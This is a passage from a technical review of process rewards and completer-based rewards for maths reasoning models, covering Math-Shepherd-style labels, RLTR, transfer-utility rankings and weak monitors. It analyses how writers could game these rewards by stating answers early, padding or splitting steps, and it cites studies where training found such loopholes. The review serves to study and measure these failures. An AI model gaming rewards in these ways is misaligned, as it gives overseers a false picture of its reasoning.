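adjusted label = min(S(h) / S(∅), 1).

The adjusted label divides by base success, whereas the gain subtracts it. Because the label is capped at 1, which is also the empty prefix's score, it can fall when a step lowers success but can't rise when a step raises it. With the weak completer in the three-step example, the prefix with the easy steps would score 1.11 without the cap and the one with the hard step 2.5, but both score 1. A wrong step that lowers success to 0.10 scores 0.28. Neither a step that gives away the answer nor a brilliant explanation can score higher than an empty prefix.

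The method worked well for training models to find errors. A PRM trained on 101,000 solutions that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had written and labelled scored 56.8 on ProcessBench, about the same as the PRM trained on human labels. Adding solutions from two larger models raised the score to 59.1.

### Rewarding the change in success

Setlur and colleagues argue that a step should be rewarded for making a correct answer more likely, not for being correct, because a model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps on the way to an answer. They object that Math-Shepherd rewards the success rate after a step rather than the change in that rate.

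In reinforcement learning, this change from just before a step to just after it is called the advantage. Setlur and colleagues call the completer that measures it the prover. For each step, the writer's reward is its own chance of eventual success plus α times the step's advantage under the prover.

The prover has to be a different model from the writer. Standard training methods already compute the writer's own advantages from the final reward, so adding them again changes nothing. The prover also can't be very weak or very strong, because its success rate would then barely change from one step to the next.

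Setlur and colleagues explore this with "best-of-K" provers, which make K attempts and succeed if any attempt is right. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. If a step raises q from 0.1 to 0.3, its advantage is 0.20 with one attempt and 0.42 with four, but only 0.03 with 32.

A hard label from eight rollouts equals, on average, the success rate of a best-of-8 prover, so it flattens the differences between prefixes. In tests with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model as the writer, a prover with four attempts worked better than one with two or 32.

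The best prover can even be weaker than the writer. A 9-billion-parameter prover guided the search of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma writer better than a copy of the writer did. According to the accompanying theorem, a useful prover's advantages should differ a lot between the steps the writer might take, and its ranking of those steps shouldn't conflict too much with the writer's. The prover's overall strength matters only insofar as it affects these two properties.

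On the MATH dataset, search guided by these rewards was over 8% more accurate than choosing among full solutions with an outcome reward model. Training with these rewards improved accuracy by over 7% compared with training on outcomes alone. Setlur and colleagues don't present these gains in accuracy as gains in clarity.

### Leakage after the subtraction

Like the gain, the advantage doesn't correct for leakage, which we can see by comparing two orders of writing. For simplicity, we assume the weak completer always succeeds once it has all three steps or the answer.

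One writer does the easy steps, then the hard step, then states the answer. The easy steps raise the completer's success rate from 0.361 to 0.40 and earn 0.039. The hard step raises it to 1 and earns 0.60, so stating the answer earns nothing. Another writer states the answer first and then explains it. Its first line earns the full 0.639 and every line of the explanation earns zero, so it has no incentive to add the explanation. Both writers earn the same total.

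A writer can only do this if it knows the answer, which limits the problem. Suppose the easy steps are already on the page, so that success stands at 0.40, and a wrong answer would lower it to 0.05. If the writer's stated answer is right with probability g, the expected advantage of stating it is

g × 1 + (1 − g) × 0.05 − 0.40,

which is positive when g is above about 0.37. A writer that has to work on the page will often do better to write the step. A strong writer that can solve the problem silently will gain by blurting out the answer, especially if the completer is weak. Unfortunately, that is the pairing people recommend for testing whether a strong model's reasoning is legible to a weaker one.

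Setlur and colleagues want the writer to reach a correct answer, so none of this is a problem for their purpose. It becomes a problem if someone treats a large advantage as evidence that a step is well explained.

The subtraction does protect against padding, because the advantages add up to the total gain and splitting one step into five earns nothing extra. Other ways of combining step scores lack this property. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that when training averaged a verifier's step scores with the outcome score, the writer learned to add more and more steps. When training instead divided by the number of steps, the writer learned to put everything in a single step.

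Leakage seems to need its own term in the reward. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) has an example from a neighbouring task, where one model rewrites a question so that another can solve it. The rewriter earns a point if the solver is right and pays a penalty λ if the new wording makes the answer too predictable:

reward = 1 if the solver is right (otherwise 0) − λ if PPL(answer | old question) / PPL(answer | new question) > τ.

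PPL is the perplexity of the answer under a judge model, which is lower when the answer is easier to predict, and τ is the tolerated ratio. The same idea could apply to steps, but legitimate help also lowers perplexity. In the three-step example, supplying the hard step would make the answer much easier to predict, so a strict τ would penalize that step along with the leaks.

### Step labels in 2026

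Researchers disagree about what a step label should measure. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines it as the probability of a correct final answer given the prefix, which is the same quantity as completer success. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) instead aims to find the first wrong step, on the grounds that correctness becomes ambiguous after that. As a compromise, *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) gives its model one output for correctness so far and another for the chance of future success.

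Judging steps by their correctness solves the problem of completers that recover from mistakes, but it doesn't prevent leakage. A line that only states the right answer contains no error, so a perfect error-finder would pass it.

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that automatic step labels can still be less accurate than those from model judges or humans, and that filtering for agreement helps. Some newer methods don't use rollouts. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trains a PRM on the Math-Shepherd solutions without their rollout labels, using only whether each final answer was right. The PRM learns an error probability for every prefix, on the assumption that a solution fails if and only if it contains a wrong step. It then combines these probabilities into one prediction for the whole solution, using a weighted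 average that gives the highest ones the most weight.

With a 7-billion-parameter base model, this scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, against 27.8 for the Math-Shepherd method and 29.1 for SCAN. The SCAN score is about half of what Ding and colleagues reported with their own data, so the choice of training solutions probably matters as much as the labelling rule. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their PRM still performs worse than those trained on human labels, and that models sometimes reach right answers through flawed reasoning, which violates the method's underlying assumption.

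Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, make room for recovery in the label itself. Their PRM estimates two probabilities for each step: b, that the step breaks reasoning that was valid, and r, that it repairs reasoning that was not. If v is the probability that the reasoning is valid, then

v after the step = v × (1 − b) + (1 − v) × r.

Suppose v is 0.90 and the writer makes a likely mistake, with b = 0.8 and r = 0. The score drops to 0.18. If the next step corrects the mistake, with b = 0.05 and r = 0.9, the score returns to 0.91. The mistake keeps its low score, and the step that fixes it gets the credit. Hard rollout labels could easily pass all of these steps, because a completer that can make the same correction will succeed from any of them.

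Gan and colleagues trained this model on a fifth of PRM800K together with a larger set of solutions labelled only by outcome. On average, it beat Zhang and colleagues' filtered PRM by 5.6% when guiding a search and by 2.1% when supplying rewards for training.

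## Training a reasoner on another model's success

Setlur and colleagues added a completer's progress at each step to the writer's usual reward. Reinforcement Learning with Transferable Reward (RLTR), which Lee and colleagues introduced in February 2026, is simpler. It cuts each response once and rewards the writer if a completer can finish it correctly.

The standard way to train a reasoning model is to reward it when its own final answer is correct. Lee and colleagues object that this gives the writer no incentive to produce intermediate reasoning that another model could pick up. RLTR adds that incentive in three steps:

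1. The writer produces a full response, including its rationale and final answer.
2. A random cut keeps the first 30% to 90% of the response, with every share in that range equally likely.
3. A frozen completer (one that training doesn't change) continues from the cut once.

The writer's reward is then

reward = 1.0 × (completer is right) + 0.1 × (writer is right) + format reward,

where "is right" counts as 1 or 0 and the last term encourages well-formed output. The completer's answer therefore counts ten times as much as the writer's own.

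In the main experiment, the writer was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the completer was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Training used about 3,000 of the harder problems in the MATH dataset. The training algorithm samples eight responses to each question and compares each one's reward with the average of the eight. Like subtracting base success, this comparison mostly cancels out the completer's ability but not leakage.

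Lee and colleagues write that RLTR encourages reasoning that is "stable, interpretable, and genuinely generalizable". Their experiments test stability and generalization, but no person or model judges whether the rationales are easier to follow. The closest they come is showing two solutions to one problem, where the conventionally trained model makes an inconsistent intermediate step and the RLTR model doesn't.

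### Results with Qwen and Llama models

The table shows results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Accuracy is averaged over single attempts. Maj@16 and Maj@64 give the accuracy of a majority vote among 16 or 64 attempts, which Lee and colleagues use as a measure of consistency.

| Writer | Training | Completer | Accuracy | Maj@16 | Maj@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | None | – | 71.0 | 81.2 | 82.6 |
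| Qwen 7B | Ordinary | – | 76.2 | 80.2 | 82.2 |
| Qwen 7B | RLTR | Qwen 3B | 77.0 | 83.8 | 84.2 |
| Qwen 7B | RLTR | Qwen 1.5B | 77.6 | 82.4 | 82.8 |
| Qwen 7B | RLTR | Llama 3B | 74.0 | 81.2 | 82.0 |
| Llama 8B | None | – | 24.8 | 51.2 | 60.8 |
| Llama 8B | Ordinary | – | 50.0 | 58.6 | 59.8 |
| Llama 8B | RLTR | Llama 3B | 45.0 | 59.2 | 63.4 |

In the main experiment, RLTR's accuracy was 0.8 points higher than ordinary training's, or about four problems in 500. Another table lists ordinary training's accuracy as 76.8 instead of 76.2, which would reduce the difference to 0.2. With majority voting, the gains are larger, at 3.6 points with 16 attempts (Maj@16) and 2.0 with 64 (Maj@64). The abstract reports a 3.6-point gain at Maj@64, but the results table lists that gain at Maj@16.

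RLTR also did better on the other test sets. Accuracy rose from 89.4 to 92.0 on GSM8K and from 33.0 to 34.8 on the science questions in GPQA. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, Maj@64 rose from 61.7 to 67.5, a gain of just over two problems. RLTR took 40 steps to reach the MATH-500 accuracy that ordinary training reached in 100, and the completer added only about 7% to the estimated computation per step.

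The results with Llama models are less favourable. A Llama writer scored 50.0 with ordinary training and 45.0 with RLTR, although its Maj@64 was higher with RLTR. When the Qwen writer trained with a Llama completer, its accuracy was 74.0, lower than with either Qwen completer or with ordinary training.

Familiar wording may explain the second result, since a Qwen completer may continue Qwen-style text more easily. But the Llama writer also had a completer from its own family, and its accuracy still suffered. Both disappointing results involve the same 3-billion-parameter Llama completer, which may be worse at finishing maths solutions and so provide a noisier reward. Size alone can't be the problem, because the Qwen completer did better with half as many parameters.

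### What an early answer would earn

RLTR cuts the whole response, so the completer can receive a prefix that already states the answer. Neither the main text nor the appendix reports any control for this. Lee and colleagues don't remove the answer, count the prefixes that contain it or score those prefixes separately. There was a precedent for at least a partial control in *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025), where a frozen model judged the reasoning without its final answer token. (That wouldn't catch an answer stated earlier in the reasoning.)

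A short calculation shows the incentive that RLTR leaves in place. This is a calculation about the reward, not a behaviour anyone has observed in RLTR's writers. Let u be the fraction of the response at which the correct answer first appears. For u between 0.3 and 0.9,

share of cuts that contain the answer = (0.9 − u) / 0.6.

The writer can raise this share by moving the answer forward or by adding text after it:

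| Response | Total tokens | Answer first appears at token | u | Cuts that contain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 800 | 0.8 | 17% |
| Answer moved forward | 1,000 | 500 | 0.5 | 67% |
| 600 tokens of checking added | 1,600 | 800 | 0.5 | 67% |

Suppose the completer succeeds 98% of the time when the prefix contains the answer and 60% of the time when it doesn't. Either change then raises the expected transfer reward from 0.66 to 0.85. This increase of 0.19 is almost twice the writer's reward for getting its own answer right.

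As with step rewards, stating the answer earlier is risky for a reasoner that has to write out its working to find it. Padding is safer because the reasoner can derive the answer as usual and then keep writing. RLTR's reward doesn't penalize length, and responses can run to 8,192 tokens.

Padding would also put more of the derivation into the early prefixes. The first 30% of the original response contains 300 tokens of the 800-token derivation, but the first 30% of the padded one contains 480. The completer would get more help even though the derivation is unchanged.

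Some models already state their answers early enough for this to matter. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, located the first mention of the answer in 935 correct maths rationales by Qwen3-8B. The median was 58.7% of the way through the rationale. With the answer at that position, 52% of RLTR's cuts would contain it. But Qwen3-8B writes long rationales with a lot of checking, while both solutions printed in the RLTR paper reach the answer only in their last lines. If those are typical, RLTR's writer started with little leakage and could have added much more.

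### Evidence for and against the prediction

Writers can learn to exploit similar rewards. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave partial credit for the correct steps before the first error in a failed solution. The writer learned to split its work into many small steps so that more of the text came before the error. When the researchers ended the credit slightly before the error, the number of steps fell substantially. This is evidence that training can find such loopholes, but because the method has no completer, it doesn't show that training found the ones in RLTR.

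The work most similar to RLTR suggests the opposite. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) cut each rationale at 25%, 50% and 75% and gave the prefixes to three completers from different families. The model that wrote the rationale earned a point each time a completer reached the same answer it had, whether or not that answer was correct. In principle, this strengthens the incentive to state an answer early, because even a wrong answer earns the reward if the completers repeat it.

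However, the rationales became shorter and more direct, and they received higher legibility ratings. Sivakumaran and colleagues also forced the trained writers to answer partway through their reasoning. The writers needed more of the rationale to answer correctly than before training. If they had learned to give the answer early or add padding, they should have needed less.

These results come from the full method, which also fine-tunes the writer on correct answers in a separate stage. With the matching reward alone, accuracy fell by an average of 3.2 points for one writer and 2.2 for the other. The results are still the best evidence that a completer-based reward doesn't have to produce early answers or padding, but they don't show what RLTR's different reward produced.

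Text after the answer is not always padding. *VERS* (2026) tested a model on 387 questions and found that stopping once its answer had stayed the same at four checks in a row was 13.7 points less accurate than letting it continue. So even if RLTR's responses did grow longer after the answer, some of the extra checking could be useful.

The paper doesn't report response lengths, which would be the easiest thing to check. Its compute estimate uses the same figure for writing responses under both training methods, so it probably assumes equal lengths.

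Early success can also be a sign that the model is taking a shortcut. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) cuts a rationale short, makes the model answer at once, and flags the rationale as a likely shortcut if the model can already earn the reward. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that shortcut reasoning often comes with high confidence in the answer from the start. RLTR rewards similar early success, although its completer may continue reasoning before it answers.

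### Explaining the gains in the writer's own accuracy

Leakage alone would not explain why RLTR's writer became more accurate than the conventionally trained one, because the writer answers the test questions without a completer.

If leakage were complete, every prefix would contain the writer's answer, and the completer would nearly always copy it. The transfer reward would then depend on whether the writer was right. That would make RLTR close to ordinary training, so the two should produce about the same accuracy. With the Qwen writer and completer, RLTR was more accurate than ordinary training on all five test sets, so it probably taught the writer something more.

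RLTR's prefixes also helped the completer more even when Lee and colleagues kept only the first 10% to 30% of the response, which should rarely contain the answer. This is further evidence against leakage as the only explanation, though padding could account for some of the advantage by putting more of the derivation into each prefix.

Clearer reasoning could explain the gains, but so could partial credit. If a writer sets up a problem correctly but makes a slip near the end, ordinary training gives the response no credit for correctness. RLTR rewards it if the cut comes before the slip and the completer finishes the solution correctly, so the writer can learn from its good start.

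Liu and colleagues found at least one correct step before the first error in 88% of 3,000 failed solutions. Their partial-credit method, with the fix for inflated steps, raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on eight maths benchmarks from 33.7% to 35.4%. This improvement didn't require a second model to follow the reasoning, so RLTR's might not either.

When Lee and colleagues gave the writer's answer and the completer's answer equal weight in the reward, accuracy stayed at 77.0 but Maj@64 fell to 82.0, slightly below ordinary training. Some of the improvement in consistency may therefore come from giving the writer's own answer less weight.

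### Rewarding sufficiency and causal importance

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (April 2026), Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues tried rewarding two properties of the rationale more directly. The first, which they call Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), is whether the rationale points to an answer without help from the question.

To measure SR, they delete exact matches of the writer's answer from the rationale. A verifier model, GPT-4o-mini, then follows the remaining text twice, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the verifier gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. Deleting exact matches removes the most obvious leaks but not strong hints. SR requires only that the two answers agree, so a clear but mistaken rationale can score 1.

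The second property, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), is how much the writer's own answer depends on its rationale. Yu and colleagues cut the rationale after each token and make the writer answer immediately. If p_k is the probability of its eventual answer after k tokens, and T is the length of the rationale, then

CIR = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T).

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. It treats each probability as a distribution over two outcomes, giving that answer or not giving it. A writer whose answer is fixed before it starts reasoning has a CIR near zero.

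CIR works against RLTR's incentive to answer early. In a simple case, the writer's probability jumps from a low value to its final value at fraction u of the rationale and stays there, so CIR equals u times the divergence between the two values. CIR then falls by 37.5% if u drops from 0.8 to 0.5, whether because the writer answers sooner or because it adds checking after the answer.

Yu and colleagues first measured both properties during ordinary training. With Qwen2.5-3B as the writer, CIR fell on 19 of 40 puzzle and reasoning tasks, and SR fell on 17. On tasks where both ended below 0.15, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well, so the rationale seems to have contributed little to the answer.

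Ordinary training gave a different result on the most difficult problems in MATH, where it raised CIR from 0.23 to 0.51, SR from 0.23 to 0.42 and accuracy from 0.11 to 0.56. RLTR also trained on harder MATH problems, so ordinary training may be a stronger baseline for good reasoning there than the puzzle results suggest. However, Lee and colleagues found that completer success fell late in ordinary training while accuracy held steady. The two papers used different writers and measures, so these results don't directly conflict.

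Adding either SR or CIR to the usual reward generally improved both properties, and accuracy stayed about the same as with ordinary training. Since a writer could raise SR by copying the question into its rationale, Yu and colleagues tried a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question, and the improvement remained. According to a model judge, the new rationales contained more concrete steps and calculations.

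Some of those concrete steps were wrong. In one printed example, a writer trained with the SR reward has to find the minimum number of swaps needed to make a string of ones and zeros alternate. It counts ten swaps for each of two possible patterns, then concludes that the minimum is −1 because both patterns need the same number. The rationale is better than a vague plan because it is specific enough for a reader to find the mistake, but a verifier that follows it could answer −1 whether or not it sees the question.

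Fine-tuning on worked solutions before reinforcement learning also improved these measures. On eight tasks where both had been close to zero, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the writer on 64 worked solutions from a stronger model, then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. CIR reached about 0.4 and SR about 0.65. Without the worked solutions, CIR ended near 0.05 and SR below 0.1.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

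The most useful change to RLTR would be to cut only the text before the answer. A program would find where the response first states the answer, then keep 30% to 90% of what comes before it. No prefix would contain a stated answer, and text after the answer would have no effect on the reward. Four training runs could then use the same writer, problems and number of steps, each with several random seeds:

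| Run | Reward | Completer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writer's answer only | None |
| 2 | RLTR as published | Qwen 3B |
| 3 | RLTR with cuts before the answer | Qwen 3B |
| 4 | RLTR with cuts before the answer | Frozen copy of the untrained writer |

For each run, researchers would record the writer's accuracy, the length of its responses and where the answer first appears. They would also measure completer success on prefixes that don't contain the answer. These prefixes would have the same number of tokens, because using the same fraction of each response would favour padded responses. The completers should include models from families that played no part in training. People would also look for errors planted in solutions from each run, to test whether the text is easier to check.

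The explanations predict different results:

- **Early answers or padding:** in run 2, the answer comes at a smaller fraction of the response than in run 1. Run 2's advantage in completer success shrinks or disappears on the answer-free prefixes.
- **Partial credit:** runs 3 and 4 are both more accurate than run 1, but people are no better at finding the planted errors.
- **Familiar wording:** prefixes from run 3 help Qwen completers more than those from run 1, but don't help other families more.
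- **Clearer reasoning:** prefixes from run 3 help completers from every family, and people find more of the planted errors.

More than one of these could be true. A writer might learn better reasoning early in training and then start padding once it becomes hard to improve further, so the measurements should cover several points in training.

Run 3 would still reward strong hints, and a text search could miss an answer written in an equivalent form. Researchers could find likely hints by making the completer answer immediately, and a person could then read the prefixes from which it succeeds.

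Lee, Lee and colleagues took 438 rationales that a model had written while able to see the answer, all of which stated the answer near the start. They deleted the line in each that first stated it, typically about 1.4% of the text, and trained a new student on what remained. That student scored 88.8% on MATH-500, compared with 64.2% for a student trained on the unedited rationales.

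## Ranking twelve reasoning models by how much their prefixes help weaker models

RLTR trains a writer to produce rationales that a completer can finish correctly. Roytburg and colleagues instead ranked twelve open-source reasoning models, without further training, by how often weak completers could correctly finish the models' rationales.

They collected 84,396 rationales on 5,000 competition maths problems (the MATH dataset), 448 graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and 1,598 logic questions from law-school admission tests (LSAT). Each writer could use up to 8,192 tokens. The two main completers were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B, with about one billion. Neither was explicitly trained to write out its reasoning.

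A program cut each rationale after every third sentence, and the completer could write up to 1,024 tokens from each cut. If the completer hadn't given a readable answer by then, the program added "The answer is" and made it continue. This happened with Llama about 98% of the time on the science and law questions.

The paper's main text restricts the scores to the 1,761 problems that all twelve writers solved, but its appendix describes scoring each writer on whatever problems that writer solved. The appendix's leakage counts fit the second description, since they cover 63,531 correct rationales and the shared problems would supply only 21,132. If the appendix is right, the completers worked on different problems for different writers.

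### First-order and second-order transfer utility

The first score is first-order transfer utility, the average completer success over all prefix lengths. If μ(x) is the success rate from prefixes that cover the first x% of a rationale, then

first-order transfer utility = average of μ(x) over x = 2, 4, …, 100.

For second-order transfer utility, Roytburg and colleagues find the shortest prefix of each rationale from which the completer succeeds. Let h(x) be the share of a writer's rationales whose first success comes at x%. The score is the entropy of these shares, divided by its largest possible value:

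second-order transfer utility = −Σ h(x) log h(x) / log 50.

The score is 0 if every first success comes at the same prefix length and 1 if first successes are spread evenly over all 50 lengths. It excludes rationales from which the completer never succeeds.

Each rationale has only one shortest prefix that lets the completer succeed, so even a small example needs several problems. Suppose three writers each solve four problems, and the completer tries the first 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of each rationale. Suppose also that once it succeeds with one prefix, it succeeds with every longer prefix of the same rationale.

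| Writer | First success on the four problems | First-order | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Helps gradually | 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% | 0.625 | 1 |
| Makes one key step halfway | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.75 | 0 |

The gradual writer's success rates at the four lengths are 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1, which average 0.625. A quarter of the first successes occur at each length, so the entropy is log 4. This example has four lengths instead of 50, so we divide by log 4 and get a normalized entropy of 1.

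The second-order score is meant to penalize writers that put the answer in the first step or hold back the crucial logic until the end. It does penalize the writer that answers at once, but it penalizes the third writer just as much. That writer might spend the first half of every proof setting up the problem and then make the one move that everything else depends on, which may well be the clearest way to write those proofs.

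Some steps matter much more than others. *Thought Anchors* (2025) describes a way to find them by resampling a rationale from the start of each sentence and measuring how much that sentence changes the final answer.

Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, give another reason to doubt that good reasoning is evenly spread. They sampled five solutions to each problem and measured how uncertain the model was about its next token at each step. With a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on the AIME 2025 maths competition, choosing the solution whose uncertainty varied most over the whole rationale gave 52% accuracy, compared with 33% for the most even one. However, the solutions with the most sudden jumps in uncertainty between neighbouring steps were right only 27% of the time. With two other models, the overall pattern was weaker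 and sometimes reversed. This is only indirect evidence about what helps a completer, because the uncertainty is that of the model writing the rationale.

The entropy can also miss leakage. A writer that suddenly gives its answer a quarter of the way through one rationale, halfway through the next and so on gets the same scores as the gradual writer. The entropy measures how the point of first success varies between problems, which needn't reflect how help builds up within any one rationale.

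### Rankings and correlations

Each figure in the table is an average over the three datasets. The answer-free column shows the first-order score computed without the prefixes in which a detector found the answer.

| Writer | Accuracy (%) | Tokens | First-order (%) | Answer-free (%) | Second-order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70 | 4,312 | 61.2 | 44.7 | 71.7 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58 | 5,716 | 60.3 | 57.9 | 64.6 |
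| DeepSeek-R1 | 70 | 4,767 | 56.9 | 52.6 | 68.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 51 | 3,783 | 52.5 | 50.1 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57 | 3,372 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64 | 3,747 | 47.8 | 45.7 | 68.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49 | 686 | 45.1 | 43.6 | 89.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53 | 696 | 44.0 | 41.9 | 90.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76 | 2,141 | 43.6 | 39.1 | 76.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68 | 3,099 | 43.3 | 42.5 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81 | 1,462 | 43.0 | 38.2 | 77.8 |
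| Magistral-Small | 62 | 960 | 41.8 | 40.7 | 85.6 |

Across the 36 combinations of writer and dataset, the first-order score had a rank correlation of −0.39 with accuracy, +0.68 with length and −0.51 with the second-order score. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate writer but ranked second to last on first-order transfer. Kimi-K2-Thinking was an exception, ranking first despite being among the more accurate writers.

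Roytburg and colleagues conclude that current training produces rationales that work for strong models but are opaque to weak ones. Differences in the problems each writer was scored on could also explain the ranking. OpenReasoning-32B solved only 29% of the GPQA questions, compared with 70% for GPT-OSS-120B. If those 29% were mostly easy questions, the completers would have done better on them whoever wrote the rationale, and even without one. The scores leave out base success, so they don't correct for this. The same concern applies to QwQ-32B on MATH, where it solved 40% of the problems and ranked fourth. Scoring every writer on the 1,761 shared problems would show whether the choice of problems explains the ranking.

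The ranking also covers only twelve writers. The published 95% interval for the correlation with accuracy, −0.42 to −0.36, comes from resampling the rationales while keeping the same writers, so it gives little idea of how the correlation would differ with twelve others.

The second-order score is close to a measure of brevity, with a rank correlation of −0.91 with length. Part of this correlation is probably an artefact of cutting after every third sentence. A completer guessing at random among GPQA's four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten tries. In a rationale of 300 sentences, the first ten cuts fall within the first 10% of the text, so first successes would cluster near the start even if the text were useless. A rationale of 30 sentences has only ten cuts, so the same lucky guesses would be spread over its whole length.

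### Removing prefixes that contain the answer

To find leaks on MATH, Roytburg and colleagues searched for the correct answer in a box or after phrases like "the answer should be". For the multiple-choice questions, they had a language model judge whether each sentence committed to the right option. The typical rationale first stated its answer 87% to 89% of the way through, and only 5% to 10% of the prefixes from the first half of a rationale contained it.

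Dropping the prefixes with a detected answer produced a new ranking that correlated with the old one at 0.87 on MATH, 0.61 on GPQA and 0.92 on LSAT. Averaging the scores over the datasets first gives 0.84. Most of the change comes from Kimi-K2-Thinking, which fell from second to ninth on GPQA, fell from first to fourth on LSAT and lost its lead on MATH. Without Kimi, the averages in the table give a correlation of 0.93.

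So leakage explains much of one model's lead but not most of the ranking. The weaker result on GPQA is less worrying because ten of the twelve answer-free scores there lie between 44% and 49.4%, close enough that small changes easily reorder the writers.

But the detectors miss some sentences that state the answer. In a check by hand, the MATH detector found 74% of them, and the other detector found 71% on LSAT and 86% on GPQA, though the GPQA figure is based on only seven sentences. About 16% of the correct MATH rationales never triggered the detector, so all their prefixes count as answer-free up to the last line.

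This may help explain why six writers scored higher on MATH after the prefixes with answers were removed, even though losing those easy successes should have lowered their scores. Another possible reason is that the remaining prefixes came from a different mix of problems. Neither detector checks for strong hints either, so the polynomial prefix that ends in "6r + 24 − 6r" would pass.

The ranking from the first half of each rationale correlated with the full ranking at 0.93 on MATH, 0.85 on GPQA and 0.96 on LSAT. Some of that agreement is automatic, because the first half supplies about half of the full score. But such high correlations would be unlikely if the differences between writers mostly came from answers near the end.

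These scores are averages over many rationales, and a single rationale's score can differ considerably. About 16% of the correct MATH rationales gave the answer before the halfway point, and a high score for one of those could mostly reflect the completer copying the answer. Tracking the completer's success before and after the answer appears, as Cheng and colleagues do, is more useful for a single rationale.

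### Wrong rationales, length and other completers

Roytburg and colleagues also gave the completers rationales that ended in wrong answers. Completer success was 33 points lower on average with these, but the model rankings on right and wrong rationales correlated at 0.78 on MATH, 0.81 on GPQA and 0.64 on LSAT. This suggests that the top-ranked models did not do well only because their answers were easy to copy, since their wrong rationales should then have been the most damaging.

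This is some evidence against copying, but a rationale can count as wrong because it was badly formatted or ran out of tokens. QwQ-32B's 40% on MATH looks suspiciously low, since the much smaller Qwen3-4B got 89%. Its "wrong" rationales also led completers to the right answer 28% of the time, more than any other writer's. Roytburg and colleagues reject formatting as the explanation because success fell so much overall, but a minority of sound rationales with missing or unreadable answers could still affect the ranking. On GPQA, completers given wrong rationales were right 22% to 24% of the time, about what guessing would achieve.

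Length is a more serious problem than leakage. A 10% prefix of OpenReasoning-32B's average rationale is about 570 tokens long, while a 10% prefix of Gemma-3-12B's is about 70, so the longer prefix can contain much more of the solution.

After the researchers subtracted the part of the first-order score that length predicts, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.73 with the original across all 36 combinations. The correlation was 0.80 on LSAT but only 0.41 on MATH and 0.44 on GPQA, and with twelve writers the last two could easily be chance. The researchers also cut the GPQA rationales by tokens instead of sentences, which gave correlations of about 0.8 with the original ranking. But they still cut at percentages of each rationale's length, so long rationales kept their advantage.

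The choice of completer mattered less. Phi's and Llama's rankings correlated at 0.80 to 0.96, depending on the dataset, and OLMo-3-7B's rankings correlated with both about as strongly. Even the rankings from Llama-3.3-70B, which could solve far more of the problems alone, correlated with Phi's at 0.92 on a sample of MATH problems and 0.81 on GPQA.

Stronger completers can still narrow the gaps between writers. On the same 151 MATH problems, the best and worst writers were 26 points apart with Phi but 16 points apart when Qwen3-4B reasoned from the prefix. The ranking stayed mostly the same, so these results are better evidence of which writers help more than of how much more they help.

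### Whether weak monitors judge the rationales better

A more independent test is whether rationales that help a completer also help a monitor find mistakes. Roytburg and colleagues showed weak models a problem with a complete rationale and asked whether the reasoning was fully correct. Some of the wrong rationales were natural failures on problems that most writers got wrong. In others, Gemini 2.5 Pro planted an error partway through and continued from it to a wrong answer.

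Precision is the share of flagged rationales that were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong rationales that the monitor flagged. The table gives the rank correlations between writers' first-order scores and Phi-3-Mini's performance as a monitor. They cover eleven writers because OpenReasoning-32B is missing from these results.

| Dataset | Errors | Precision | Precision, controlling for length | Recall |
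|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Planted | +0.90 | +0.84 | +0.62 |
| MATH | Natural | +0.87 | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| LSAT | Planted | +0.82 | +0.73 | −0.32 |
| LSAT | Natural | +0.66 | +0.45 | +0.59 |
| GPQA | Planted | +0.77 | −0.09 | −0.36 |
| GPQA | Natural | −0.31 | −0.15 | −0.69 |

The maths results are the best sign that the score captures something useful beyond the completion task, and leakage doesn't seem to explain them. If the answer-free scores replace the first-order ones, using the paper's figures for each writer, their correlation with precision on maths is 0.84 for planted errors and 0.89 for natural ones. On LSAT, it is 0.88 for planted errors. These recalculated correlations don't control for length.

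A correlation between rankings can also make modest differences look large. Phi's precision with planted errors on MATH was between 86% and 100% for all eleven writers. With natural errors it ranged from 72% to 95%, so those differences would matter more to someone using the monitor.

On GPQA, no association remains after accounting for length. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that a weak monitor lacks the scientific knowledge to check these rationales, even when they are easy to continue. Phi caught none of Kimi-K2-Thinking's natural errors and 2.5% of DeepSeek-R1's, although those two models had the highest first-order scores in the test.

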